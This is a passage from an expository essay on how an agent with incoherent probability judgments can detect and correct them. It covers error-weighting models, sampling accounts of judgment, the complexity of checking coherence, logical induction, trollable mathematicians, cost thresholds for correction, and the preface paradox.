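Correlated errors also reduce how much an agent can learn by approaching a question in several ways. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade. They also assign it 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they do not, and consider the two cases equally likely, which implies a probability of 0.65. Combining this with the direct estimate gives 0.67. If the errors are independent, the variance falls to a third of the direct estimate's variance. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the combined estimate is still 0.67, but the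 variance falls only to two thirds.

### Where the error sizes come from

Lindley and colleagues asked the man in the cause-of-death example to give a range for each probability, and took a wider range to indicate a larger error. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, suggest asking how far each number would be likely to shift on further reflection. Someone who gives a probability of one half to a coin landing heads would hardly change it, but might greatly change the same probability for Oxford beating Cambridge in the Boat Race. Brown and Lindley admit that it is unclear how much reflection to imagine, or what kind. The method may also be circular, because reflection would itself involve resolving inconsistencies.

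These ranges are judgments by the same fallible person, so they can also be inconsistent. Correcting them would require judgments about their errors, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the investigator is coherent. They defend this assumption by arguing that someone with pencil and paper can often find and fix mistakes they made in conversation. They add that the same judgments about error can be used for many problems, which makes the effort more worthwhile.

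The forecaster can use the inconsistency to partly check the stated error sizes. With independent errors of 0.05 and 0.15, the total should miss 1 by about 0.16 on a typical day, so an excess of 0.2 is not unusual. If the forecaster had claimed errors of only 0.02 and 0.04, an excess of 0.2 would be more than four times the typical amount, and the claim would look doubtful. From the excesses over many days, the forecaster could estimate the sum of the two variances, but would need other evidence, such as each source's past accuracy, to tell how much each number contributes.

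### Whether there are underlying credences to recover

The internal approach assumes that coherent credences exist behind the incoherent ones. Brown and Lindley, two of its inventors, doubted this, asking whether there is a coherent person inside each real one, and whether there is only one. They see some appeal in the idea that all of a person's experience determines a single right set of opinions, but they do not claim to have shown it. They also worry about giving up the idea completely, because if no way of processing a person's opinions were better than another, there would be no reason to analyze a decision.

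They describe a case in which the assumption seems to fail. A government official comparing the harms that nuclear waste might cause judged one death as bad as twenty cases of sterility, and the birth of one impaired child as bad as two deaths. Those judgments imply that one such birth is as bad as forty cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he put the figure at 1.1. He had thought about sterility mainly as a limit on population growth in one comparison and as a personal tragedy in the other. Averaging 40 and 1.1 would have produced a number that matched neither view. The official resolved the conflict by considering both aspects in every comparison.

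Lindley and colleagues mention that one could instead set rules for which corrections are acceptable, without assuming underlying credences. If someone states 0.62 for an event and 0.34 for its negation, one such rule would keep the corrected credence in the event between 0.62 and 0.66. They were unsure whether anyone could find convincing rules that would narrow the choice to a single answer.

The weighting rule also works without underlying credences if the errors can be measured against something else. A weather forecaster can compare past estimates with how often it rained. It is less clear what the errors could be measured against when forecasting an energy crisis or any other one-time event.

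### Good rules that give incoherent answers

Errors can also come from a sensible way of making estimates. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and then hedging the result. Someone who has seen a single throw knock a coconut off its stick at a fair should not conclude that every throw will succeed. If the event happened in *S* out of *N* cases, the model's estimate is

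(*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*),

which amounts to adding *β* imaginary successes and *β* imaginary failures. With *β* equal to 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. This is the best Bayesian estimate for someone who initially thinks that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If that is right, an estimate from four cases has an average squared error of 0.028 with the imaginary cases and 0.042 without them.

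But the estimates are inconsistent. Suppose the forecaster recalls four similar days, of which one had heavy rain, one had light rain and two were dry.

| Method | Heavy rain | Light rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the days recalled | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| One imaginary day added to each side | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Nearest coherent correction of the row above | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.556 |
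| One imaginary day for each kind of weather | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

In the second row, the estimates for heavy and light rain add up to 0.667, while the estimate for rain as a whole is 0.5. The forecaster added one imaginary day of heavy rain when judging heavy rain and one of light rain when judging light rain, but only one imaginary day of rain when judging rain as a whole.

This explains how a sensible agent could end up with incoherent credences, but it does not show that correcting them would do harm. The nearest coherent correction improves the total Brier score by about 0.009 whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster could also get coherent answers from the start by adding one imaginary day each for heavy rain, light rain and dry weather, as in the last row, and using the resulting seven days for every question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prior,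 called a Dirichlet prior, is easy to calculate with, and that their generic prior is not the best when it is clear what is being judged. They suggest that people may use the generic one because everyday questions are ambiguous. For example, if a throw counts only when the coconut survives its fall, "success" combines two events, and the Dirichlet prior would require a different formula.

Incoherence can also arise because people recall different cases each time. Suppose the forecaster estimates the chance of rain by counting the days they recall, plus one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day. In the morning, the forecaster recalls three wet days, which gives a credence of 4/5, or 0.8, in rain. In the afternoon, the forecaster recalls one dry day and two wet ones, which gives a credence of 2/5, or 0.4, in no rain. If the six days are all different, the best response is to pool them,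 which gives 6/8, or 0.75, for rain and 0.25 for no rain. Correcting both credences equally, to 0.7 and 0.3, is too cautious because it counts the imaginary days twice. A forecaster who remembers only the two credences, and not the days behind them, cannot discover this.

Zhu and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one by Costello and Watts, in which people don't hedge but misread their memories. Each recalled case has a probability *d* of going into the wrong category, so a wet day counts as dry or a dry day as wet. If the underlying probability is *p*, the average estimate is

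(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

The 2026 paper *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes this as a model in which people's internal probabilities are coherent but noise corrupts the judgments they express. The internal approach rests on a similar assumption.

When *d* equals *β*/(*N* + 2*β*), the two models give the same average estimates for single events. For example, using four cases plus one imaginary case on each side gives the same averages as misreading one memory in six. Both models pull estimates toward one half, which violates the weighting rule's assumption that errors average out to zero. An agent with this bias can still pass some consistency checks. Probability theory requires the credences in *A* and in *B* to have the same sum as the credences in "*A* and *B*" and "*A* or *B*". If the pull is equally strong on all four, the bias cancels out and the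 agent passes this check.

The models explain judgments of conditional probability, such as the probability of rain given that it is cold, differently. In the noise model, people sort through all their memories and may misread both the rain and the cold, whereas in the Bayesian sampler they recall only cold days. Zhu and colleagues tested the difference by asking 84 people about combinations of cold, rainy, windy and cloudy weather. The sampler fit the average answers of 52 people better, and the noise model fit those of the other 32 better. When the researchers compared the models on the full spread of each person's answers, the noise model did better if it was allowed large enough samples. It therefore remains unclear how much people hedge and how much they misremember.

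Sampling also explains why an agent's incoherence can be a sign of inaccuracy. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts estimated how often various three-card combinations would come up. The study compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another, so that the same answers could not affect both measures. Of the 30 comparisons made in each group, 25 showed a significant positive link for the novices, 16 for the amateurs and 27 for the experts. A simulation in which some people drew one sample and others drew ten reproduced the pattern, since larger samples make estimates both more coherent and more accurate. A forecaster whose numbers often fail to add up should therefore suspect their other estimates too,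 but adjusting the numbers to add up does not provide the information that more samples would have given.

### Disagreements about error

Lindley and colleagues point out that two estimates from one person present the same formal problem as estimates from two people, so a theorem about disagreement is relevant to the forecaster. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if ideal Bayesians start from the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if each has private information.

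Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, extended this to agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because their computation is limited. The theorem assumes both agents agree that their estimates satisfy certain easy-to-compute consistency constraints. If they still agree to disagree about some quantity, they must also disagree about an average error, to a similar degree and in a stronger sense. This average is the same in every state of the world, so private information about the world cannot explain why they disagree about the average.

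Suppose one weather bureau gives a probability of 0.8 for rain and another gives 0.6, and each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own. If they meet Hanson's conditions, they disagree about how far off one of them tends to be, as well as about what each has seen on its radar.

If the forecaster's morning and afternoon estimates are like those of two such agents, the forecaster should look for evidence about the methods that produced the estimates as well as about clouds. The theorem doesn't determine which estimate is better, and it doesn't cover agents with different priors.

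### Correcting beliefs by one's own track record

Roush's *Second Guessing* proposes a rule for correcting a credence using evidence about one's own reliability. Suppose a witness is 95 percent sure that John committed a murder, and then learns that confident eyewitnesses are often mistaken. Roush argues that the witness's new credence should be the probability that such a belief is true, given that the witness holds it with 95 percent confidence. If people in the witness's position are right 70 percent of the time, the new credence should be 0.7. The rule can also raise a credence if the record shows that the person is usually underconfident.

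This resembles the external approach, except that the forecaster is both the investigator and the subject. Roush bases the rule on the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match what one takes the objective probabilities to be. The forecaster can estimate these probabilities from their own record of hits and misses.

Applying the rule separately to each number can leave the forecaster incoherent. Suppose it has rained on 75 percent of the days when the forecaster's credence in rain was 0.8, and stayed dry on 30 percent of the days when the credence in no rain was 0.4. The recalibrated credences are 0.75 and 0.3, which still sum to more than 1. Both records can be accurate, because they cover different days.

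Roush recommends using the most specific group of past cases that seems relevant and has data. Here, that means the days when the forecaster gave 0.8 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. If it rained on 14 of 20 such days, the new credences are 0.7 and 0.3, which are coherent because both come from the same days. The forecaster does not need to estimate error sizes or assume that the errors are independent. But with only 20 days, the frequency of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the correction. Reducing it to 0.03 would take more than 230 such days.

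Roush uses the same shortage of data to answer the worry that self-correction might never end. After moving from 0.8 to 0.7, the forecaster could ask how reliable the new credence is. Answering that requires a record of days on which the forecaster recalibrated from 0.8 to 0.7, and there are fewer of those days than before. Each further correction needs a more specific record, and Roush suspects that most people run out of relevant evidence after the first one.

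## Computational results: what finding and removing every inconsistency costs

Every correction described so far started from a conflict the forecaster had already noticed. Checking whether 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1 takes a moment, but finding every conflict among a few hundred beliefs can take longer than any computer could run. Computer scientists have worked out how hard the problem is, and some have designed agents that remove their inconsistencies gradually rather than all at once.

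### Checking a whole set of credences

*Probabilistic Satisfiability*, by Finger and De Bona, opens with a puzzle about three friends who go to the same bar. At least two of them are there every night, but each claims to go on only 60 percent of nights. The three claims cannot all be true, because the average number of friends there would then be 1.8, and it has to be at least 2. But any two of the claims could be true together, so an agent that compared them two at a time would find no conflict.

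A complete check has to consider every combination of true and false. For the three friends there are eight, and four of these have at least two friends at the bar. The agent gives each permitted combination an unknown probability and looks for values that meet three conditions:

- None of the probabilities is negative.
- They add up to 1.
- For each proposition, the combinations in which it is true add up to the agent's credence in it.

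This is a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. If it has a solution, the credences are coherent. If it has none, a second linear program always has one, and that solution is a set of stakes on the propositions that forms a Dutch book. In the bar example, a bookmaker buys three tickets from an agent for $60 each, and each ticket pays $100 if a particular friend turns up. The bookmaker spends $180 and collects at least $200.

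A similar program finds the nearest coherent credences. These are two thirds for each friend when nearness is measured by squared distance, and the correction guarantees an improvement of about 0.013 in the Brier score.

The problem is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every independent proposition and exceeds 10³⁰ for a hundred propositions. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in an earlier paper also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-complete, so no shortcut is likely to work in every case. A computer can quickly verify a coherent fit once it has one, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be quickly verified. No known method solves all such problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

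If *m* credences are coherent, some fit assigns nonzero probability to at most *m* + 1 combinations. Such a fit is quick to verify, but finding which combinations to use is hard.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete even if no proposition involves more than two basic claims, although that case is easy without probabilities. They translated a known hard problem into credences. Suppose an engineer has three radio channels for many transmitters, and some pairs of transmitters interfere if they share a channel. For each transmitter, an agent has a credence of 1/3 that it uses channel 1, 1/3 that it uses channel 2, and 1/3 that it uses channel 3. The agent is also certain that no transmitter uses two channels and that no interfering pair shares one.

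If these credences are coherent, any combination with a positive probability is a working plan for the engineer. Conversely, the engineer can turn any working plan into two more by rotating the channels, and giving each of the three plans a probability of 1/3 produces exactly the agent's credences. So anyone who could quickly check such credences for coherence could also quickly solve the general channel problem, which is NP-complete.

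Computing the degree of incoherence is at least as hard as deciding whether the credences are coherent, because the degree is zero exactly when they are. Finding the nearest coherent correction is also at least as hard, so an agent with limited computation often cannot calculate this correction, even though it is guaranteed to be more accurate than the original credences.

Some sets of beliefs are much easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for propositions that involve at most two basic claims each, as long as the links between the claims form a tree, with no loops. A forecaster could use it if their belief about each day's weather were linked only to their beliefs about the day before and the day after.

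For other sets, programmers use column generation, which *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes. The computer solves the program for a few combinations, searches for another that would improve the fit, and repeats this with the new combination included until no other would help. This saves memory, but each search can itself be an NP-complete problem. Even so, by 1991 researchers had solved problems with 300 sentences and 140 basic claims, which have more than 10⁴² combinations.

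That was possible because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Finger and De Bona generated random problems with 40 basic claims, four probabilities and a varying number of constraints that had to hold with certainty. As the number of constraints grew, the share of coherent problems fell from almost all to almost none. The hard problems clustered near this transition, at around four constraints per claim. People don't acquire beliefs by drawing constraints at random, so it is unclear how near the transition a person's beliefs lie.

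### Repairing only the beliefs that matter

An agent that cannot check everything can check the beliefs that bear on its current question. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and the computer scientist Renata Wassermann developed this idea for full beliefs under the name of local change. Suppose an agent believes all of the following:

1. It will rain tomorrow.
2. If it rains, the club will cancel the match.
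3. The match will go ahead.
4. The ferry will sail tomorrow.
5. The ferry never sails on Sundays.
6. Tomorrow is Sunday.

Suppose someone asks whether the match will go ahead. Beliefs 1, 2 and 3 are relevant and form a minimal conflict. The agent gives up one of them, perhaps belief 3, and answers that the club will cancel, without examining its beliefs about the ferry.

Ignoring the ferry saves time and keeps the contradiction there from affecting the answer about the match. In classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition, so beliefs 4, 5 and 6 together imply both that the match will go ahead and that it will not. An agent that reasons only from the relevant beliefs can still give a sensible answer, but it will keep believing that the ferry will sail until a question about the ferry comes up.

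The more serious danger is overlooking a relevant belief. Suppose the agent also believes that the club never cancels matches on Sundays. Beliefs 1, 2 and 6 together conflict with this belief, so giving up belief 3 did not make the agent's beliefs about the match consistent. Giving up belief 1 would have resolved both conflicts. An agent that searched only for sentences about rain and the match, and never considered what day it was, would miss the second conflict.

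Hansson also studied a more thorough method, in which the agent finds every minimal conflict and removes at least one belief from each. There are now three minimal conflicts, and removing beliefs 1 and 4 would break them all. Logic alone gives no reason to remove those two rather than, say, 2 and 5, so the agent still needs to know which beliefs are more reliable.

Listing every minimal conflict can also take too long. Suppose an agent believes a twenty-step argument whose conclusion contradicts another of its beliefs, and has two separate reasons for each step. Each way of choosing one reason per step gives a different minimal conflict, so there are 2²⁰, more than a million. Giving up the argument's starting point would resolve them all, but an agent working through the list might not notice this.

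Partial repair of credences has similar problems. It can miss a conflict that involves three beliefs, as in the bar example, and a repair that changes only one belief can increase the incoherence elsewhere.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Sometimes an agent cannot see a conflict because it has not done the necessary reasoning. An agent may know exactly how to calculate the digits of π without having calculated the 87,653rd, so it is unsure whether that digit is even. The probability axioms leave no room for this kind of doubt. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed an agent that does have room for it and that becomes more coherent the longer it reasons. They describe the agent's credences as prices in a market:

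1. **The agent sets prices.** Each day it gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. **A theorem prover publishes proofs.** Each day's theorems rule out some combinations of true and false.
3. **Traders buy and sell.** A trader is a computer program that sees the prices so far and decides what to trade. Its running time on day *n* can grow only as fast as some fixed power of *n*.
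4. **Traders value what they hold.** They work out what their cash and shares would be worth in each combination that the theorems have not yet ruled out.

A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no such trader can exploit.

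This requirement is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book. A logical inductor may lose some money to a trader, and it may be vulnerable to schemes that would take too long to compute.

Suppose the agent is searching for prices and considers 0.8 for "the digit is even" and 0.4 for "the digit is odd". One trader exploits pairs of prices that don't add up to $1. When they add up to more, it sells as many shares in each sentence as the excess, and when they add up to less, it buys. Here it would sell 0.2 shares in each, collect 24 cents and owe 20 cents whichever sentence is true. It has nothing to gain if the prices add up to exactly $1, and can profit otherwise.

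Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist by considering an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, by the number of shares it would trade. Repeating this adjustment can fail to find suitable prices. Here, it turns 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.6 and 0.2, and then back into 0.8 and 0.4. But Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment would leave some set of prices unchanged, as long as small changes in price cause only small changes in trading. The agent searches for approximately these prices by brute force.

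This trader would accept prices of 0.7 and 0.3, but also 0.9 and 0.1, so other traders have to narrow the choice. For example, one might use the observation that about half of the digits of π are even to bet against any price far from 0.5.

The agent has to defend itself against infinitely many traders. It gives each trader a budget and combines them into one large trader, adding a new trader each day and giving less weight to those later in the list. It sets prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, so the combined trader's total gain stays below $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

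### What holds in the limit and what holds today

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, because if it kept moving between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limits are fully coherent. The price of every theorem converges to 1, the price of every sentence the axioms refute converges to 0, and sentences the axioms leave undecided get probabilities that are consistent with one another.

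Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the agent learns how certain sentences are related well before it can tell which of them are true. For example, if a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then three sentences give its possible outputs on input *n*. On day *n*, the agent's prices for those three sentences add up to nearly 1 once *n* is large enough, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than *n* days. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the agent's prices for each new group eventually add up to about 3.

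But "large enough" can mean any number of days, so none of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. Someone could set all of an inductor's prices to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor, because exploitation requires profits that grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an inductor that, on day 17, prices a sentence at 0.01 and the conjunction of that sentence with another at 0.12.

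No computer program could even calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any confidence level below 1, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. A mathematician could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a confidence level that the price failed to stay above after the named day. One search would have to succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below 1. This would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

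Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It is extremely slow and cannot concentrate on a question that somebody wants answered. It is useful to a bounded agent as a standard, because it shows that an agent can be incoherent every day and still reason well, provided it does not leave the same easily detected pattern of mistakes in place forever. However, it doesn't determine which mistakes the agent should correct now.

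### Bets that nobody may ever settle

One problem with using bets to judge beliefs about mathematics is that a bet on an open conjecture may never be settled, whereas a bet on whether it will rain tomorrow is settled by tomorrow night.

If bets can go unsettled, the Dutch book argument rules out credences in a conjecture and its negation that add up to more than 1, but not credences that add up to less. Suppose an agent's credences are 0.8 in the conjecture and 0.4 in its negation. A bookmaker who sells the agent a ticket on each, paying $1 if it is proved true, collects $1.20 and will never owe more than $1, so the profit is safe even if nobody settles the conjecture. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.2, the bookmaker has to buy the tickets instead, for a total of 80 cents, and collects nothing until somebody finds a proof or a refutation.

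Logical induction avoids this gap through its rule for valuing tickets. Once the theorem prover publishes "one or the other is true", a pair of tickets, one on each statement, counts as worth $1, even if neither ever pays out. The rule is reasonable for judging beliefs, but the trader may never collect the profit.

A second problem is that no computer program can recognize every theorem, so every real agent is incoherent somewhere, and someone with more computing power can find bets that guarantee a profit against it. One response is to consider only bookmakers who know no more than the agent does. The argument then requires the agent to be coherent only with respect to the logical links it has already found, which is a more reasonable demand. For example, the forecaster has to correct the credences of 0.8 and 0.4 only after noticing that they concern the same day.

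The argument is weaker again when applied to how beliefs should change over time. To show that an agent should conditionalize on each new proof, the argument has to assume that the agent already has credences about which proofs will turn up, and that the bookmaker can find out more than the agent knows. The second assumption drops the restriction that made the demand reasonable. Conditionalizing on proofs also lets someone who states only truths push a credence up and down forever.

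### Leading a mathematician up and down

Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves this for agents whose credences are computable, are coherent with respect to "and", "or" and "not", and never give a theorem a probability of zero. The simplest version of the proof, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, starts with any sentence *A* in which the agent's credence is strictly between 0 and 1.

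The first step is to find a theorem *B* in which the agent's credence given *A* is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise the agent's credence given *A* would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that the axioms refute. A program that computed these credences could then tell theorems from refutable sentences, which logicians have proved no program can do.

The second step is to show the agent a proof of "*A* implies *B*". This is a theorem too, because *B* is. Suppose the agent's credence in *A* is 0.8 and its credence in *B* given *A* is exactly 1/2:

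| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| *A* but not *B* | 0.400 | 0 |
| Not *A* | 0.200 | 0.333 |

The proof eliminates half of the ways in which *A* could be true and none of the ways in which it could be false. The odds on *A* fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. In general,

new odds on *A* = old odds on *A* × credence in *B* given *A*,

so each proof of this kind at least halves the odds. If every proof halves them exactly, the credence in *A* goes from 0.8 to 0.667, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.2 after four proofs. To raise it again, the troll finds theorems that the agent does not expect if *A* is false, and proves that "not *A*" implies them. Each of those proofs at least doubles the odds.

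This can go on forever if *A* is undecidable. Otherwise, it ends once somebody proves or refutes *A*, but until then the troll can make the agent almost certain of the wrong answer.

Each step looks sensible by itself. Demski compares it to losing some confidence in the axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory, after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The trouble comes from a one-sided selection of consequences. A reader of Demski's post suggested following each proof about *A* with one about "not *A*", which might keep the credence within a narrower range. Demski worries less about hostile strangers than about agents misleading themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. A forecaster could be misled in a similar way if an assistant mentioned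 only the conflicts that count against rain.

Another suggestion was that the agent should consider why it is seeing a particular proof. Someone drawing conclusions from the colored balls that a friend takes out of a pit should want to know whether the friend is choosing them at random. Sam Eisenstat's repair, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents, builds a model of this into the agent's prior:

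1. Give every sentence a positive probability of being drawn. Call the probability for a sentence *s* μ(*s*).
2. Imagine nature announcing true sentences one at a time. It draws each one at random with these probabilities, and redraws if the sentence contradicts what it has already announced.
3. Let the agent's credence in *s* be the probability that *s* appears somewhere in the sequence.
4. When the agent sees a proof, it updates on the fact that nature announced this sentence at this position, not just on the sentence being true.

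As long as *s* is undecided, nature might announce either *s* or its negation next, so the agent's credence in *s* always stays between μ(*s*) and 1 − μ(not *s*). The credences also converge to a single probability distribution, which depends on which sentences nature eventually announces but not on their order.

The repair shows that credences can converge under Bayesian updating, but it may constrain them only slightly before they do. There are infinitely many sentences, so most have a tiny probability of being drawn. If μ(*s*) and μ(not *s*) are both one in a million, the guarantee allows the credence in *s* to move anywhere between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before it settles. Logical inductors also converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, because a trader could profit from a price that kept swinging. Neither method guarantees convergence by any particular time.

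### When to stop correcting

An agent without unlimited time needs to know when a conflict is too small to bother with. Suppose two credences should add up to 1 but exceed it by *e*. The nearest coherent correction takes *e*/2 off each, which guarantees a Brier gain of

2 × (*e*/2)² = *e*²/2.

This is 0.02 for the forecaster's excess of 0.2 but 0.0002 for an excess of 0.02, so correcting an excess one tenth as large brings one hundredth of the benefit.

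Let *v* be the value of improving the Brier score by one point, and let *c* be the cost of making the correction. The guaranteed gain covers the cost only if

*e* > √(2*c*/*v*).

If a point is worth $100 and a correction takes 50 cents' worth of time, the forecaster should ignore any excess below 0.1. Correcting an excess of 0.2 gains $2, while correcting an excess of 0.02 gains only 2 cents. A forecaster who knows which credence is less reliable can expect to gain more, so correcting a somewhat smaller excess may be worthwhile.

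The forecaster also has to use computation to look for a conflict before knowing the size of the excess. If the two credences have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15, as in the previous section, *e*² averages 0.025, so the average guaranteed gain is 0.0125, or $1.25. Checking such a pair and correcting every excess is worthwhile if the total cost is less than $1.25.

The statistician I. J. Good called this kind of reasoning Type II rationality, which means maximizing expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later built resource-rational analysis, a research program in psychology, on a similar idea. They explain human habits of thought as good uses of limited time and computation. But working out whether a calculation is worthwhile also takes computation. A fixed threshold, such as 0.1, avoids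 repeating this work for every conflict. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a more flexible approach from artificial intelligence, in which a separate process sets the precision of the calculations and allows more effort when more is at stake.

The threshold is unreliable when the excess the agent can see is part of a larger conflict. In the earlier example with credences of 0.51, 0.5 and 0.8, correcting only the first two guarantees a gain of 0.00005, so a forecaster following the rule would stop. Correcting all three guarantees 0.0147, almost 300 times as much. In the example of the friends at the bar, no two claims conflict on their own. A forecaster with a little time left may therefore do better by checking one more related belief than by removing a small excess from two.

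The rule can also fail when the stakes are high. Suppose the organizer of an outdoor concert can pay $505,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000 if it rains. This is worth doing if the chance of rain is above 0.505. The organizer has credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain, which together exceed 1 by only 0.02. Paying is worthwhile according to the first credence, but not according to the second, which implies a 0.49 chance of rain. Moving to the nearest coherent credence in rain, 0.5, improves the Brier score by only 0.0002, but by that credence the organizer would save $5,000 on average by not paying. With so much money involved, it would also make sense to look for better evidence.

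A much larger excess can be harmless. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3. Credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain both favor carrying it, since the second implies a 0.6 chance of rain. Correcting the chance of rain to any value between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to the same choice. So before correcting a conflict, an agent can check whether the conflicting beliefs would lead it to act differently.

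The rule also fails for anyone who has to bet at their stated prices, because the sure loss is proportional to *e*, not *e*². On $100 tickets, an excess of 0.02 costs $2, and a bookmaker could take another $2 every day.

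## Arguments for leaving some inconsistencies in place

When correcting an inconsistency takes more effort than it is worth, an agent is better off ignoring it. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and argue that an agent can reasonably keep inconsistent beliefs after noticing them, even when it has time to think. Others defend methods of judgment that inevitably produce occasional inconsistencies, because they expect more consistent methods to be wrong more often.

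### An author who expects mistakes

Authors often take the blame in a preface for any errors that remain in the book. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, observed that some authors sincerely believe their books contain errors. An author whose earlier books needed corrections has good reason to expect mistakes in the new one. But the author also believes each claim in the book, and these beliefs cannot all be true, because a book whose claims are all true has no errors.

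Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the author should be about 95 percent sure that the book contains an error.

The author could try to restore consistency by giving up a claim, but no claim looks worse than the others, and giving up one would hardly help. The author would have to give up 232 of the 300 claims before the rest were more likely than not to be free of errors, and about 230 of those 232 would be true.

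Giving up the belief, stated in the preface, that the book contains errors looks just as bad. Talbott (2005), a review of Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place*, retells its story of Professor X, a historian who knows that every earlier book in his field contained errors. Two of his colleagues check details more carefully than he does, and he expects errors in their new books too. If his full beliefs had to be consistent and include everything that follows from them, he would have to believe that his own new book has no errors. Christensen then imagines a large cash prize for any book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X would have to believe that he will win it, so he might turn down a good deal on a used car because he expects to be able to afford a better one soon.

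Makinson's tentative solution is to distinguish a set of rational beliefs from a rational set of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set as a whole is not, so the author must change it. Makinson admitted that this conclusion might be unwelcome, and did not suggest which belief to give up.

### Whether full beliefs have to be consistent

Christensen concludes that logic constrains credences through the probability axioms, but that consistency is not an ideal for full beliefs.

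*Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) describes an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Suppose a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 9. A belief then gains points on average if its probability is above 0.9, so the author should believe all 300 claims and the preface. That set scores 270.5 on average. Dropping the preface lowers the average to 270.0, and dropping a claim instead lowers it to 269.6. Easwaran and Branden Fitelson replace consistency with a weaker requirement, that no other set of full beliefs is certain to do at least as well and does better in some cases.

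This requirement still rules out believing both that it will rain and that it will not, since suspending judgment on both always scores better. But it allows someone to believe that each ticket in the thousand-ticket lottery will lose, because 999 of those beliefs will be true and one will be false, which always scores 999 − 9 = 990. So how harmful an inconsistency is depends on how many true beliefs come with the false one.

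The author can have a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.95 in the preface without contradiction, because these credences fit a single probability distribution. An agent that used only credences would therefore have nothing to correct. However, people use full beliefs partly to avoid calculating with probabilities, and appealing to credences does not settle how they should reason with full beliefs. If the author believes whatever is more than 90 percent likely, they can believe a conclusion that depends on ten of the book's claims, at 0.904, but not one that depends on eleven, at 0.895. The author cannot tell where to stop from the full beliefs alone.

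Talbott argues that a similar paradox arises for credences. Psychologists have shown that even people with statistical training violate the probability axioms, so it would be absurd for one of those psychologists to insist that all his own credences were coherent. Talbott's second example resembles Christensen's earlier case, in which someone doubts a carefully checked proof because of past mistakes. A colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles presented a new proof a year later. Because of the earlier error, he had good reason to keep some doubt about the new proof until others had checked it, even if that made his credences incoherent.

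### Using beliefs that contradict each other

In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so someone who keeps one needs a way to avoid inferring arbitrary conclusions from it. The philosopher Harman (1984) answers that logic describes what follows from what, not what a person should infer. When a conclusion follows from someone's beliefs, they should sometimes give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. People who discover that their beliefs are inconsistent may also lack the time or ability to work out the best way to change them. Harman advises them to put up with the contradiction, at least sometimes, and keep it fairly isolated.

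For the forecaster with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, isolation would mean not using both numbers in one calculation. Suppose the forecaster runs a stall that sells umbrellas on wet days and ice cream on dry ones, and makes $100 either way. Using both credences, the forecaster would expect to make

0.8 × $100 + 0.4 × $100 = $120,

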